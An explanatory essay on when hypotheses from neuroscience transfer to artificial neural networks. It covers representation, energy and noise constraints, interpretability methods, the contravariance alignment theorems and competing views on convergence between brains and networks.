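# Judging When a Neuroscience Hypothesis Will Transfer to Artificial Networks

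## What it means for a brain-based hypothesis to transfer

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Brains inspired the early designs, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, still take many hypotheses from neuroscience. Some of these hypotheses have been useful. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* recounts how a 2005 study of human neurons that fire for one particular person, whatever the picture looks like, inspired the work on similar "multimodal" neurons in artificial networks. Other hypotheses mislead, such as the idea that a network depends most on the units with the clearest preferences, which is suggested by neuroscientists' long focus on neurons of that kind. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett,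 Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews ablation experiments, in which researchers switched off units and measured how much accuracy fell, and a unit's preference for one class of image had little to do with the size of the drop.

A hypothesis about brains transfers when it turns out to be true of an artificial network and useful for understanding it. It is hard to tell beforehand which hypotheses will transfer. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that he used to think the link to neuroscience was superficial, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found. He also warned readers to watch for differences. In 2026 he asked the neuroscientists at Cosyne, the main computational neuroscience conference, for help with language models. *What's going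 on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by an attendee, agrees that such models are easier to study than brains but describes them as unlike brains in some fundamental ways.

### What researchers borrow

Many of the hypotheses that transfer are about representation, meaning what the activity of neurons stands for and how that activity is spread across them. The standard example is edge detection. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond best to an edge at a particular angle, and units in the early layers of networks that learn to recognise objects respond similarly.

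A claim about learning describes how experience changes the connections, for instance that each connection changes only in response to what happens at its own two ends. A claim about representation can transfer even when the claim about learning does not. For example, edge detectors appear in artificial networks trained by a method that brains probably cannot carry out exactly.

Researchers also borrow methods of analysis from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed representational similarity analysis for recordings of brain activity, and others later applied it to networks. It compares two systems according to which stimuli each treats as alike. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a variable off a network's internal activity, is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis in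 brain imaging. A method can give wrong results in a network, even though it is not itself a claim that can be true or false. It may also give wrong results in brains without anyone noticing. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their common tools help them quickly find what they are looking for, and proposes testing those tools on artificial networks.

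### Artificial networks in outline

A unit, or artificial neuron, takes in a list of numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With the most common such function in image networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, the unit's activity is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is an adjustable offset. A negative sum gives zero. ReLU activity therefore shares one property with a neuron's firing rate, non-negativity: it cannot fall below zero.

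Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. AlexNet, the image classifier that made such networks famous in 2012, has eight layers and 60 million parameters (weights and offsets). It is a convolutional network, so many units apply the same weights at different places in the image. This sharing leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study in the early layers than in their biological counterpart. Olah, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), counts about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision in the network InceptionV1, against roughly 150 million neurons in human V1.

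Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output through every layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training program slightly adjusts all the weights to lower the loss. This process repeats many thousands of times, and nobody decides what any unit in the middle layers will respond to.

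Most language models are transformers, which have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes both components as reading from the stream and adding their output back to it. According to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a stream with 768 coordinates and 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward units each. That makes 36,864 feed-forward units in all.

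Feed-forward units are usually treated as a transformer's neurons, although in GPT-2 their activations can dip slightly below zero, unlike a neuron's firing rate. A coordinate of the residual stream is a worse match because it has no lower bound. Superposition is another problem, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions of activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, notes that features then interfere with one another and single units respond to several unrelated things. A hypothesis about neurons may therefore be false of a network's units but true of some of its directions.

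### Biological constraint and task structure

Neuroscientists usually sort explanations into three levels, following David Marr. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of these levels to networks. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. When adding numbers, for example, the computation is finding a sum, one algorithm is working column by column and carrying the one, and the implementation may be pencil marks or transistors.

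Whether a brain-based hypothesis transfers to artificial networks depends on whether the differences in implementation change the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, separate details that constrain the algorithm from details that merely support whatever algorithm is running. They compare the brain to a computer, where how the manufacturer dopes the silicon is vital to the machine but rules out no program, whereas finite memory rules out some. In a brain, redundant ion channels support the algorithm by keeping a neuron's electrical behaviour steady as temperature changes. Whittington and Dorrell bet that only a few details constrain the algorithm, chiefly non-negative firing and limited energy. They call this thesis "a long way from substantiated", and it is weakest in areas like vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

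A biological constraint is a limit that applies to brains but not necessarily to networks. Task structure is the goal and the regularities in the data that any system solving the task must deal with. If edge detectors come from the structure of images and the need to recognise things in them, a network that learns the same task should develop them too, as networks do. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats such cases as convergent evolution, one of several theories of why brains and networks might come to resemble each other. If a phenomenon comes from a constraint, there is no reason to expect it in a network unless something in the network plays the same role. Often task structure and a constraint both contribute, and the constraint has an effect only on certain tasks.

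### Energy, noise and local learning in the two systems

The mammalian brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*. Much of this energy goes to signalling. One spike, the electrical pulse a neuron signals with, uses around 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, according to *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*, and this limits how many spikes a population of neurons can sustain. How the energy is divided is less certain. *Synapses* reports a first estimate of 47% for spikes and 34% for the currents they set off in receiving neurons. Researchers later adjusted this estimate because the spike figure was based on squid axons, which are less efficient than vertebrate axons.

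A network's electricity bill hardly depends on whether its units are active or silent, at least on ordinary hardware, so training puts no pressure on activity by itself. Barrett and colleagues observe that the practical limit is a different one, fitting into computer memory. The nearest thing to an energy cost is a weight penalty. The training program minimises

loss + λ × (sum of all squared weights),

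where λ sets how much large weights cost. This resembles the expense of keeping up strong connections more than the expense of firing. Researchers who want a counterpart to spikes add a penalty on activity instead, and Whittington and Dorrell think that the brain's own cost probably involves both.

Brains are noisy. At most synapses (the junctions between neurons), about half of the spikes that arrive release no transmitter, as Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) explain in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*. The probability of release at central synapses ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Some of the variability that experimenters see in the cortex may come from inputs they did not record rather than from noise, though *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* gives reasons to think that a large part is real noise. Noise is also hard to separate from energy use. Earlier modelling that Rusakov and colleagues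 cite found that release probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 carry the most information per release, so unreliable synapses may be partly a way of saving energy.

A trained network normally has no internal noise apart from tiny rounding errors, so the same input gives the same activity. The usual counterpart to synaptic failure is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at every step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The match is loose because dropout silences a whole unit rather than a single connection, and it normally stops when training ends, whereas synapses keep failing for life.

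*Learning, fast and slow* (2022) reduces the drivers of change at a synapse to three variables: the firing of the sending neuron, the voltage of the receiving neuron and, optionally, the concentration of a neuromodulator such as dopamine. Such a rule is local because it uses only information available at the synapse. Backpropagation is not local, because its correction to a weight in an early layer depends on the weights in all later layers, and a synapse has no evident access to those.

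This contrast has become less stark. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control a device with two groups of four or five neurons that pushed it in opposite directions. The two groups received opposing error signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input, and the mice failed to learn when the team inhibited those signals, according to the McGovern Institute, where the team works. Teaching signals tailored to particular neurons are a central part of backpropagation. The claim that brains learn locally therefore rules out less than it seemed to, although such signals are only part of backpropagation and a signal that arrives at a neuron's own dendrite is still local information.

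### What full access allows

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists several things that researchers can do with an artificial network but neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, or can do only roughly. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without recording noise, read all the weights, and return to the same units a year later. In an animal, the experimenter can record only a sample of neurons for a limited time, and no other laboratory can examine those neurons again.

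In an ablation, researchers switch off chosen units and measure what changes, as in a lesion study of a brain. In a transformer, this usually means setting the activity of a feed-forward unit to zero at nearly every token. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this procedure. Some experimenters instead substitute the unit's average activity, which disturbs the rest of the network less. The effects can be very specific. In an image-generating network that the Bau Lab describes, ablating twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels. However, the rest of the network may compensate for the lost units, which limits what researchers can conclude from an ablation.

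Activation patching, which overwrites an activation, is a more precise tool. As *MURANO* (2026) describes it, the experimenter runs the network on one input and saves the activity at some location. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, inserts the saved activity at the same location, and measures how the output changes. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the location carried information that the network uses.

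Retraining with one condition changed is the operation that bears most directly on transfer. A researcher can train a network, then train it again from the same random starting weights on the same data with, say, a weight penalty added. Nobody can do this with an animal, by raising the same mouse a second time without any need to save energy. Whittington and Dorrell give a simple case. In linear networks, which have no nonlinearity such as ReLU, many different arrangements of weights perform the same task, so a researcher can infer little about what a network does from its internals. Adding a weight penalty during training removes this ambiguity by leaving only one arrangement for each function.

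### Three outcomes and four questions

A borrowed hypothesis may hold as it stands, as edge detection does, or it may fail. The idea that the most selective units matter most has largely failed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes selectivity as a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task, but notes that some interpretable units do have a causal role.

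Some hypotheses hold in an artificial network only if someone adds a constraint like the one thought to act on the brain. For example, neurons with similar preferences lie close together in the visual cortex, plausibly because long connections take up space and energy. An ordinary network has no physical layout, so this hypothesis doesn't apply to it. But in work that Whittington and Dorrell cite, networks develop realistic maps when their units have positions and long connections are penalized. This is good evidence about why brains have maps. Whether it counts as transfer depends on which network we care about, because a hypothesis that needs a special penalty can't be used to predict anything about a language model trained without it. It isn't always clear which constraints are special, since ReLU and weight penalties are already part of many standard training recipes.

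Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. What produces the phenomenon in brains?
2. Does the network share that cause?
3. Does the phenomenon come and go when the cause is switched on and off?
4. Does a non-biological explanation fit as well?

Neuroscientists often disagree about the answer to the first question, and when they do, the cause behind a borrowed hypothesis is unsettled. Answering the second requires examining how the network was trained, not how closely its units resemble neurons. Researchers can answer the third by retraining the network, provided that only the constraint changes. A penalty strong enough to alter the units may also make the network worse at its task, and the lower performance could then have produced the effect.

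It is easy to skip checking why a network shows a brain-like pattern. The pattern may come from the data, the architecture or the way the experimenter selected units. It may also be an accident of training. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) lists as unresolved how much the structure of trained networks reflects general computational constraints rather than peculiarities of the training algorithm or the starting weights. One easy check is to look for the pattern in an untrained baseline, which is the same network with random weights. If the pattern is already there, learning did not produce it.

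## Why brains and artificial networks might share structure

Brains and artificial networks may show the same pattern because the task produces it in both, because both share some limit, or because the designers built it into the network without noticing. Researchers disagree about which explanation is usually right, so they also disagree about what should transfer. Some emphasize the difficulty of the task most, while others emphasize the whole set of conditions under which a system develops, or a few biological details. Sceptics think the brain is a poor source of ideas, and would look instead for cases where engineers and neuroscientists reach the same idea separately.

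### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins (2024) proposed the contravariance principle. Under this principle, a network of a given size and type has fewer settings of its weights that solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be similar in important respects. If recognising objects in natural scenes is hard enough, a brain and a network that both do it well are likely to do it in similar ways, and hypotheses about how the brain does it should often transfer to the network.

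Cao and Yamins left "hard" and "similar" informal. Yamins and Aran Nayebi define both in *Contravariance Theory* and prove theorems about them. They compare two networks, A and B, one layer at a time. Write z(x) for the list of sums that a layer computes for input x, before it applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Two layers are weakly aligned if a single linear map, plus an offset, turns A's list into B's for every input in the task:

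z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a.

Many comparisons between networks and brains fit a map of this kind, which allows each unit of B to be any mixture of A's units. Strong alignment is much stricter because it requires each unit of B to be one unit of A, possibly multiplied by a constant. Two strongly aligned networks have the same privileged axes, meaning that their single units correspond, not just the layer as a whole.

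The first theorem shows that on a hard task, weak alignment in two adjacent layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one. To see why, suppose two units in A carry the values u and v, while two units in B carry u + v and u − v. A linear map converts one pair into the other. After ReLU, A passes on max(0, u) and max(0, v), which bend where u = 0 and where v = 0. B passes on max(0, u + v) and max(0, u − v), which bend where u = −v and where u = v. A linear map can't move these bends, so the next layers of A and B will not be weakly aligned. Therefore, if the next layers are weakly aligned, B's units can't have been mixtures of A's.

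This only works if the bends matter. Yamins and Nayebi count a ReLU unit as used if the task's inputs take it across zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. A unit that never crosses zero is either always silent or simply passes its input along, and the network could do the same job without that nonlinearity. They then define m(ε) as the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can bring its loss down to ε. This is their measure of how hard the task is for that layer. If A's layer has d units, and A solves the task to that standard, then

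AxisAlign ≥ m(ε) / d,

where AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units that match a unit of B. Take a layer of 100 units and a task that requires 60. At least 60% of A's units must then have a counterpart in B, and the remaining 40 may or may not. If the task required only five, the guarantee would be 5%.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so there is also a soft version:

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d − E² / (κ²d).

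E combines the alignment errors in the two layers, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks under comparison and on how close a match is required. If E were four times κ, the guarantee in the example would drop from 60% to 44%. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate κ for any real architecture, though they think rough estimates are possible. Until someone makes them, the soft version gives the direction of the effect but no prediction to compare with data.

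Thobani and colleagues (2025) trained several networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from different starting weights. A linear map could predict one network's activity from another's fairly well just before the nonlinearity in each layer, but much less well just after it. The fit then recovered at the next layer. This pattern is called zippering because the networks separate and rejoin like the teeth of a zip. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that each network mixes some irrelevant quirks of its own into its units, and that the weights into the next layer remove them. This would explain why two networks are weakly aligned.

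The zippering theorem explains the rejoining. It starts at the final layer, where two networks that solve the same task can plausibly agree, and works backwards. It requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates or cancels the work of others. In a minimal network, there is almost always only one way to produce the final layer's values from the layer before. Two networks with the same final values must therefore have matching units one layer earlier, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. The argument could fail if one network contained a null network, a stack of layers that each do something but together change nothing, because it could still give the same answers as a network without the stack. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality excludes most null networks, and that the rest depend on exact coincidences among the weights,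 which have zero probability if the weights are drawn at random.

Here too the soft version loses strength. For a layer some steps before the end, it guarantees that the fraction of matching units is at least

1 − e² (L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)² d).

The final mismatch is e, each L is the largest factor by which an error can grow in one step backwards, and θ is the required closeness of match, with 1 meaning exact. If d is 100, θ is 0.9, e is 0.1 and every L is 2, the guarantee is 96% one step back, 84% two steps back and 36% three steps back. At four steps the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. These values are made up, but errors multiply this way whenever the Ls are greater than 1, so in a deep network the final layers would have to agree very closely for the theorem to guarantee much about the early ones.

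### Are real networks minimal, and are their tasks hard?

The first bound is weak for very wide layers. If the task requires 60 units, the guarantee is 6% for a layer of 1,000 units and 0.6% for a layer of 10,000. Wide networks may still align, since the theorem matches every unit that A uses, and A may use many more than the minimum. But if A uses 5,000 units where 60 would do, the theorem applies only if B's layer is weakly aligned with A's, which means B needs counterparts of all 5,000. The difficulty of the task doesn't require B to have that many.

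Yamins and Nayebi reply that people often misjudge how much spare capacity networks have. A network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer, and the bound depends on units. They point out that ImageNet covers a huge range of images compared with the few thousand units in a typical layer, and that bigger language models trained on more data keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Improvement with size is consistent with a task that needs more units to reach a lower loss, but it doesn't show what fraction of a given layer the task needs. To measure that fraction, Yamins and Nayebi suggest narrowing a layer and retraining, or removing units and seeing when performance drops.

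A second gap is that training could in principle steer networks towards weights for which zippering fails. Such failures have zero probability when weights are drawn at random, but trained weights are not random draws. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect training to do this, but they leave the question open.

The best empirical support comes from Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained recurrent networks on easier and harder tasks. These networks feed their activity back into themselves over time. On harder tasks, networks with different starting weights developed more similar dynamics, even though their weights became more different. Contravariance predicts this, since many arrangements of weights can carry out the same computation. The evidence from language models is more mixed. A comparison of several dozen models found similar patterns of activity at similar relative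 depths, but an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2020) found that models with different architectures could have similar layers while their individual neurons differed. Weak alignment therefore seems common in language models, but there is less evidence for strong alignment.

In a transformer, the theory predicts strong alignment for the units inside feed-forward blocks and, in a modified form, for attention heads. It predicts only weak alignment for the coordinates of the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for privileged axes in vision transformers and reported a negative result. Yamins and Nayebi answer that the tests were run on the residual stream. They could be right, and repeating the tests on feed-forward units would show whether they are.

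The theory also affects how to interpret representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which stimuli they appear to treat as alike. The theorems count exact copies of a unit as one axis, but copies can change the result of this analysis. Two networks with the same axes and different numbers of copies can therefore look unrelated. So can a network and a brain if the electrodes sampled some kinds of neuron more than others. Across a collection of models, Soni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between scores from representational similarity analysis and scores from a method based on linear maps. A poor score on representational similarity analysis is weak evidence against transfer until someone has ruled out copies and uneven sampling.

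A unit can match across two networks without having a single clear meaning. If both networks have a unit that responds to cat faces, car bonnets and blue text, they are strongly aligned in that unit, but a neuroscientist's hypothesis that each neuron stands for one thing is false of both.

### Systems share what their circumstances share

The theorems compare systems that solve the same task, but brains aren't trained to label photographs. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that capable networks converge even when their tasks differ, because all the data come from one underlying reality. Part of their evidence is that the representations of networks trained on images and networks trained on text align more than shared data or architecture can obviously explain. Yamins and Nayebi treat this convergence as a different and weaker effect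 than contravariance. If the hypothesis is correct, much of what is true about how brains represent the world should transfer to any sufficiently capable network, whatever its training.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues against this view. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, can't see red but sees ultraviolet light, which brings out features of flowers that people can't see. The hypothesis is that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, so two systems share representations where their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings. A network's are mainly its architecture, training data and objective.

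On the Platonic view, as Bosch and colleagues describe it, a representation that only one system has is a mistake or a sign of unfinished learning. Other researchers call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. On the Umwelt view, a difference may instead be a good solution to a different problem. If so, differences between systems should be systematic rather than scattered as errors would be.

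Systematic differences among brains and networks are common. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. Among humans, learning to read produces a patch of visual cortex specialised for words, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to Pokémon. Most image classifiers with standard training rely on texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Networks also differ from one another in consistent ways when researchers vary their depth, dropout or just their starting weights.

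The evidence from other species counts only weakly against the Platonic hypothesis, which is about systems with enough data and capacity. A shrimp and a human differ in both. Bosch and colleagues answer that a bee with more brain and more data still would not have human representations. That seems likely, but nobody can run the experiment, and they present it as the view they lean towards. The texture bias is better evidence, because networks with this bias are good at their task and still differ from people in a consistent direction. The effect of starting weights is awkward for both hypotheses. Two networks that differ only in their random seeds have the same data, objective and architecture, so their constraints overlap almost completely, and on a plain reading the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that they will be alike.

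Bosch and colleagues make a stronger argument when they question which networks have been tested. People took the photographs, chose the categories and built the architectures, often with the visual system in mind. If many such networks resemble each other and the human brain, the reason may be that researchers have sampled only a small range of possible networks. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on material that is much less human, such as smells or echolocation, to find out where the resemblance stops. No result could completely refute their position, since they accept that some representations may be universal. For example, a bat's echoes, a rat's whiskers and a person's eyes can all indicate a solid object in the way, which they would attribute to overlapping needs.

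A weakness of the hypothesis is that "constraint" can mean almost anything about a system, so researchers can nearly always find one afterwards that explains a difference. The hypothesis becomes useful when they name the constraint in advance. For example, a researcher considering whether to apply a claim about the visual cortex to a network would write down what the network's data and objective have in common with an animal's life before looking at any units.

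The two camps also start from evidence that seems to conflict. Yamins and Nayebi try to explain why, across many models, those that perform better on a task also tend to predict brain activity better. Bosch and colleagues cite more recent work in which better performance does not necessarily improve the match. They add that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, the score expected from how well people's brains predict each other. Both findings can hold if the link is strong among weak models and fades among good ones. Measurement is part of the problem, because a flexible linear map can make very different models look equally brain-like. Bosch and colleagues want more sensitive comparisons, while Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field stop searching for the right comparison, since loose and strict comparisons should agree on hard tasks. But that advice depends on minimality, which nobody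 has measured, so giving up the strict tests would be premature.

### Which biological details make a difference

Under the Umwelt hypothesis, dozens of constraints could matter. Whittington and Dorrell expect a few to matter most, and their reasoning relies on symmetries, which are changes to the inside of a network that leave its output exactly the same. Because of symmetries, knowing what a network computes does not tell you what its single units will look like, but biological details rule out some of the possibilities.

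| Symmetry | Change that leaves the output alone | Details that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Multiply a unit's activity by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant | The cost of spikes and of strong connections |
| Rotation | Replace units with mixtures of each other, and let the next layer undo the mixing | Firing that can't be negative; most forms of energy cost |
| Permutation | Swap two units along with all their connections | The cost of long connections; genetic cell types |

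Scale is the simplest example of a difference in weights that doesn't change a network's output. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4 produces the same output as one with weights of 2 and 2. The squared weights add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second, so a penalty on squared weights favors the second.

Whether minimising energy favours one rotation of the axes over another depends on how energy is measured. Suppose two units have activities 3 and 4. Rotating the axes can turn these into 5 and 0, and the next layer can rotate them back. If energy is the sum of squared activities, it is 25 either way, but if it is the plain sum, it drops from 7 to 5. Which axes use the least energy across all inputs also depends on the statistics of the task. Requiring activities to be non-negative also breaks the symmetry between rotations, because most rotations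 would make some activities negative. Combined with pressure to minimise energy, this requirement favours neurons that each code for one variable, provided the variables are sufficiently independent.

The pressure to keep connections short, which probably explains the maps in the visual cortex, breaks permutation symmetry because swapping two distant neurons would lengthen their wiring. Genes also assign some neurons particular roles. By Dale's law, for instance, a neuron releases either excitatory or inhibitory transmitters, so excitatory and inhibitory neurons are not interchangeable.

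This overlaps with contravariance. Strong alignment ignores scale and permutation, and the first theorem effectively proves that rotation symmetry disappears on hard tasks. But the two theories give different reasons. Yamins and Nayebi's explanation needs only the bend in the nonlinearity, with no energy cost, and they expect similar results with nonlinearities such as GELU, which lets activity go slightly negative. Whittington and Dorrell's explanation depends on non-negativity and an energy cost. The theories also make different predictions about the units. Contravariance implies that two networks will settle on the same axes, but not that each axis will represent a sensible variable.

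The symmetries discussed so far concern only how a network implements an algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell also think a few details influence which algorithm it learns, and they illustrate this with a variant of exclusive-or (XOR) from Jarvis and colleagues. XOR is the rule "one or the other but not both". In the standard task, four points sit at the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label. No straight line separates the labels, so a network needs its nonlinearity to solve the task. The variant adds a third coordinate that separates the labels by a distance Δ, so the network can solve it using that coordinate alone.

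Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units do that when Δ is large, using two units. When Δ is small, they solve the XOR problem properly, with one unit for each point. The two algorithms are easy to tell apart by looking at the units. An energy argument explains the switch. Reading a small difference requires large weights. In a two-layer network with a squared-weight penalty, the minimum penalty for reading the difference rises about tenfold when Δ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, while the penalty for the XOR solution hardly changes.

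However, Jarvis and colleagues had already explained the switch without energy costs, by the network settling on whichever algorithm it learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that energy costs give the same result, but they don't rule out learning speed as the explanation. The example therefore establishes that an energy budget could determine the algorithm, but not that one did in these networks or in a brain.

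Whittington and Dorrell argue that only a few details matter, namely non-negative firing, limits on energy and limits on space. They also include the broad architecture, which goes beyond individual neurons. For example, on the same kind of memory task, ordinary recurrent networks learn to keep each item of a sequence in its own slot of activity, as the prefrontal cortex seems to, while recurrent networks with a separate memory store learn a solution more like the hippocampus's.

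They put local microcircuits, the layers of the cortex, neuromodulation and neurotransmitters in a middle group of factors that affect how neurons implement an algorithm but not which algorithm they implement. They expect many more factors to play a lesser role, including ion channels, spikes as opposed to rates, plasticity rules, dendrites, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), gene expression, the balance of excitation and inhibition, and oscillations. If they are right, someone studying a language model will learn little from a hypothesis about gamma rhythms but may learn a lot from one about efficient coding.

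They offer this second list only "if pushed". As exceptions, they note that some neurons compute with the timing of spikes, and that dopamine can tag memories at synapses and so influence which ones the brain replays later. Their evidence comes mostly from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers have a fair idea of the algorithm. Oddly, the list counts plasticity rules among the details that matter less, even though local learning is one of their own examples of a detail that constrains. They say they are concerned with how trained circuits work, not with how those circuits learn. That is a fair limit for an article, but it leaves open whether a local learning rule would lead a network to different representations.

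### Inspiration and convergence

On each of these theories, the brain is a reasonable place to look for hypotheses about artificial networks. Sceptics argue from the history of AI that neuroscience contributed less to the field's standard success stories than people think. To tell from brain data which details are worth copying, a researcher already needs a theory of the computation, and such theories have mostly come from other fields, including information theory, statistics and engineering.

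Convolutional networks are the most popular example of artificial networks that drew on neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple cells" in the cat's visual cortex, each of which responded to a particular arrangement of light in a particular place. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neocognitron on their recordings, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989. These networks all assume shift invariance, meaning that different units in a layer detect the same pattern in different places.

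Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradicted from the start the assumption that one filter is copied across the whole image. They reported cells with differently shaped receptive fields, some symmetrical and some not. The fields spanned 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, a wide range given that the sharpest part of human vision covers about one degree. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974 they also showed that the fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

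Copying the same filter weights across the image was the design's most valuable feature because it made the networks practical, even though the biological evidence was against it. When a network applies a 5-by-5-pixel filter at 784 places, it has to learn 25 weights if they are shared and 19,600 if they are not.

I think the recordings were still useful. Fukushima took from them the idea of local detectors whose outputs feed into later, more general ones, and that idea also survived. But the history shows that copying the biology faithfully would have been a mistake, and nothing in the recordings indicated which parts to leave out.

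In temporal-difference learning, a system learns to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the method, knew the literature on animal learning well. They published models of classical conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using much the same experimental results, but only the later model used temporal-difference learning. The famous dopamine findings came later still. Between the two models, Sutton and Barto had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. If the conditioning data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they might have found it in 1981. But animal learning had helped to set the problem they worked on in those years, so the data may have been necessary but not sufficient. Comparing two publications cannot rule that out.

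Artificial networks can also come to resemble brains through convergence rather than inspiration. If engineers devise an algorithm because it works and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, both have some reason to think it is a good one. Convergence is only a rough guide, though, because an excellent algorithm can have no counterpart in the brain. One example is how language models handle time. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, brains encode time in the continuing activity of recurrent circuits, among other mechanisms. Transformers instead attach a position to each token. This helped them avoid a problem in training recurrent networks, where the error signal fades or explodes as it passes back through earlier steps.

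Convergence is also weaker evidence when the network and the brain are not independent. If a convolutional network develops a hierarchy like that of the visual cortex, this is partly because people designed it with layers of local detectors. Bosch and colleagues' concern about human-inspired architectures applies to many comparisons between brains and image networks.

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra uses citations between the two fields to assess how much neuroscience has contributed to AI overall. He finds that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Mostly tools pass from AI to neuroscience, and much of what passes the other way is classical concepts. He writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles", which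 fits the sceptical history quite well.

One of two replies on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argues that citations may understate the influence, and suggests a less quantitative way to trace it, by following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The limitation is real, because engineers who trained in neuroscience may use what they learned for years without citing it. A single citation can also reflect a lot of influence or very little. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer, as The Transmitter recounts, spends a chapter on whether the machine is sufficiently brain-like, but a citation count would record only one link, to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper on neural networks.

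The other reply is that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. The growth in papers is compatible with Duarte's findings, since a literature can grow and stay narrow. The parallels would be evidence of influence only if the designers had taken them from neuroscience. If the designers arrived at them independently, the parallels are convergence, which fits the sceptic's view.

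Duarte's summary also barely covers the methods that AI researchers have taken from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes machine-learning researchers who look for circuits in networks using tuning measurements, stimulation and silencing, and it warns of pessimistic results about how hard such circuits are to find. Sharing these methods matters for interpretability, but neither it nor any other measure of neuroscience's influence can show that a hypothesis about brains is true of networks. Researchers can cite a misleading idea for decades, and a correct one may turn up in networks whose designers had never heard of it.

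### Where the accounts disagree

The hypothesis that recognising objects depends on their overall shape is true of people to a fair extent, but it doesn't transfer to most image classifiers, which rely more on texture. An image of a cat with an elephant's skin would distinguish the two strategies, because shape favours the answer "cat" and texture favours "elephant". The theories differ about what it would take to make a network use shape.

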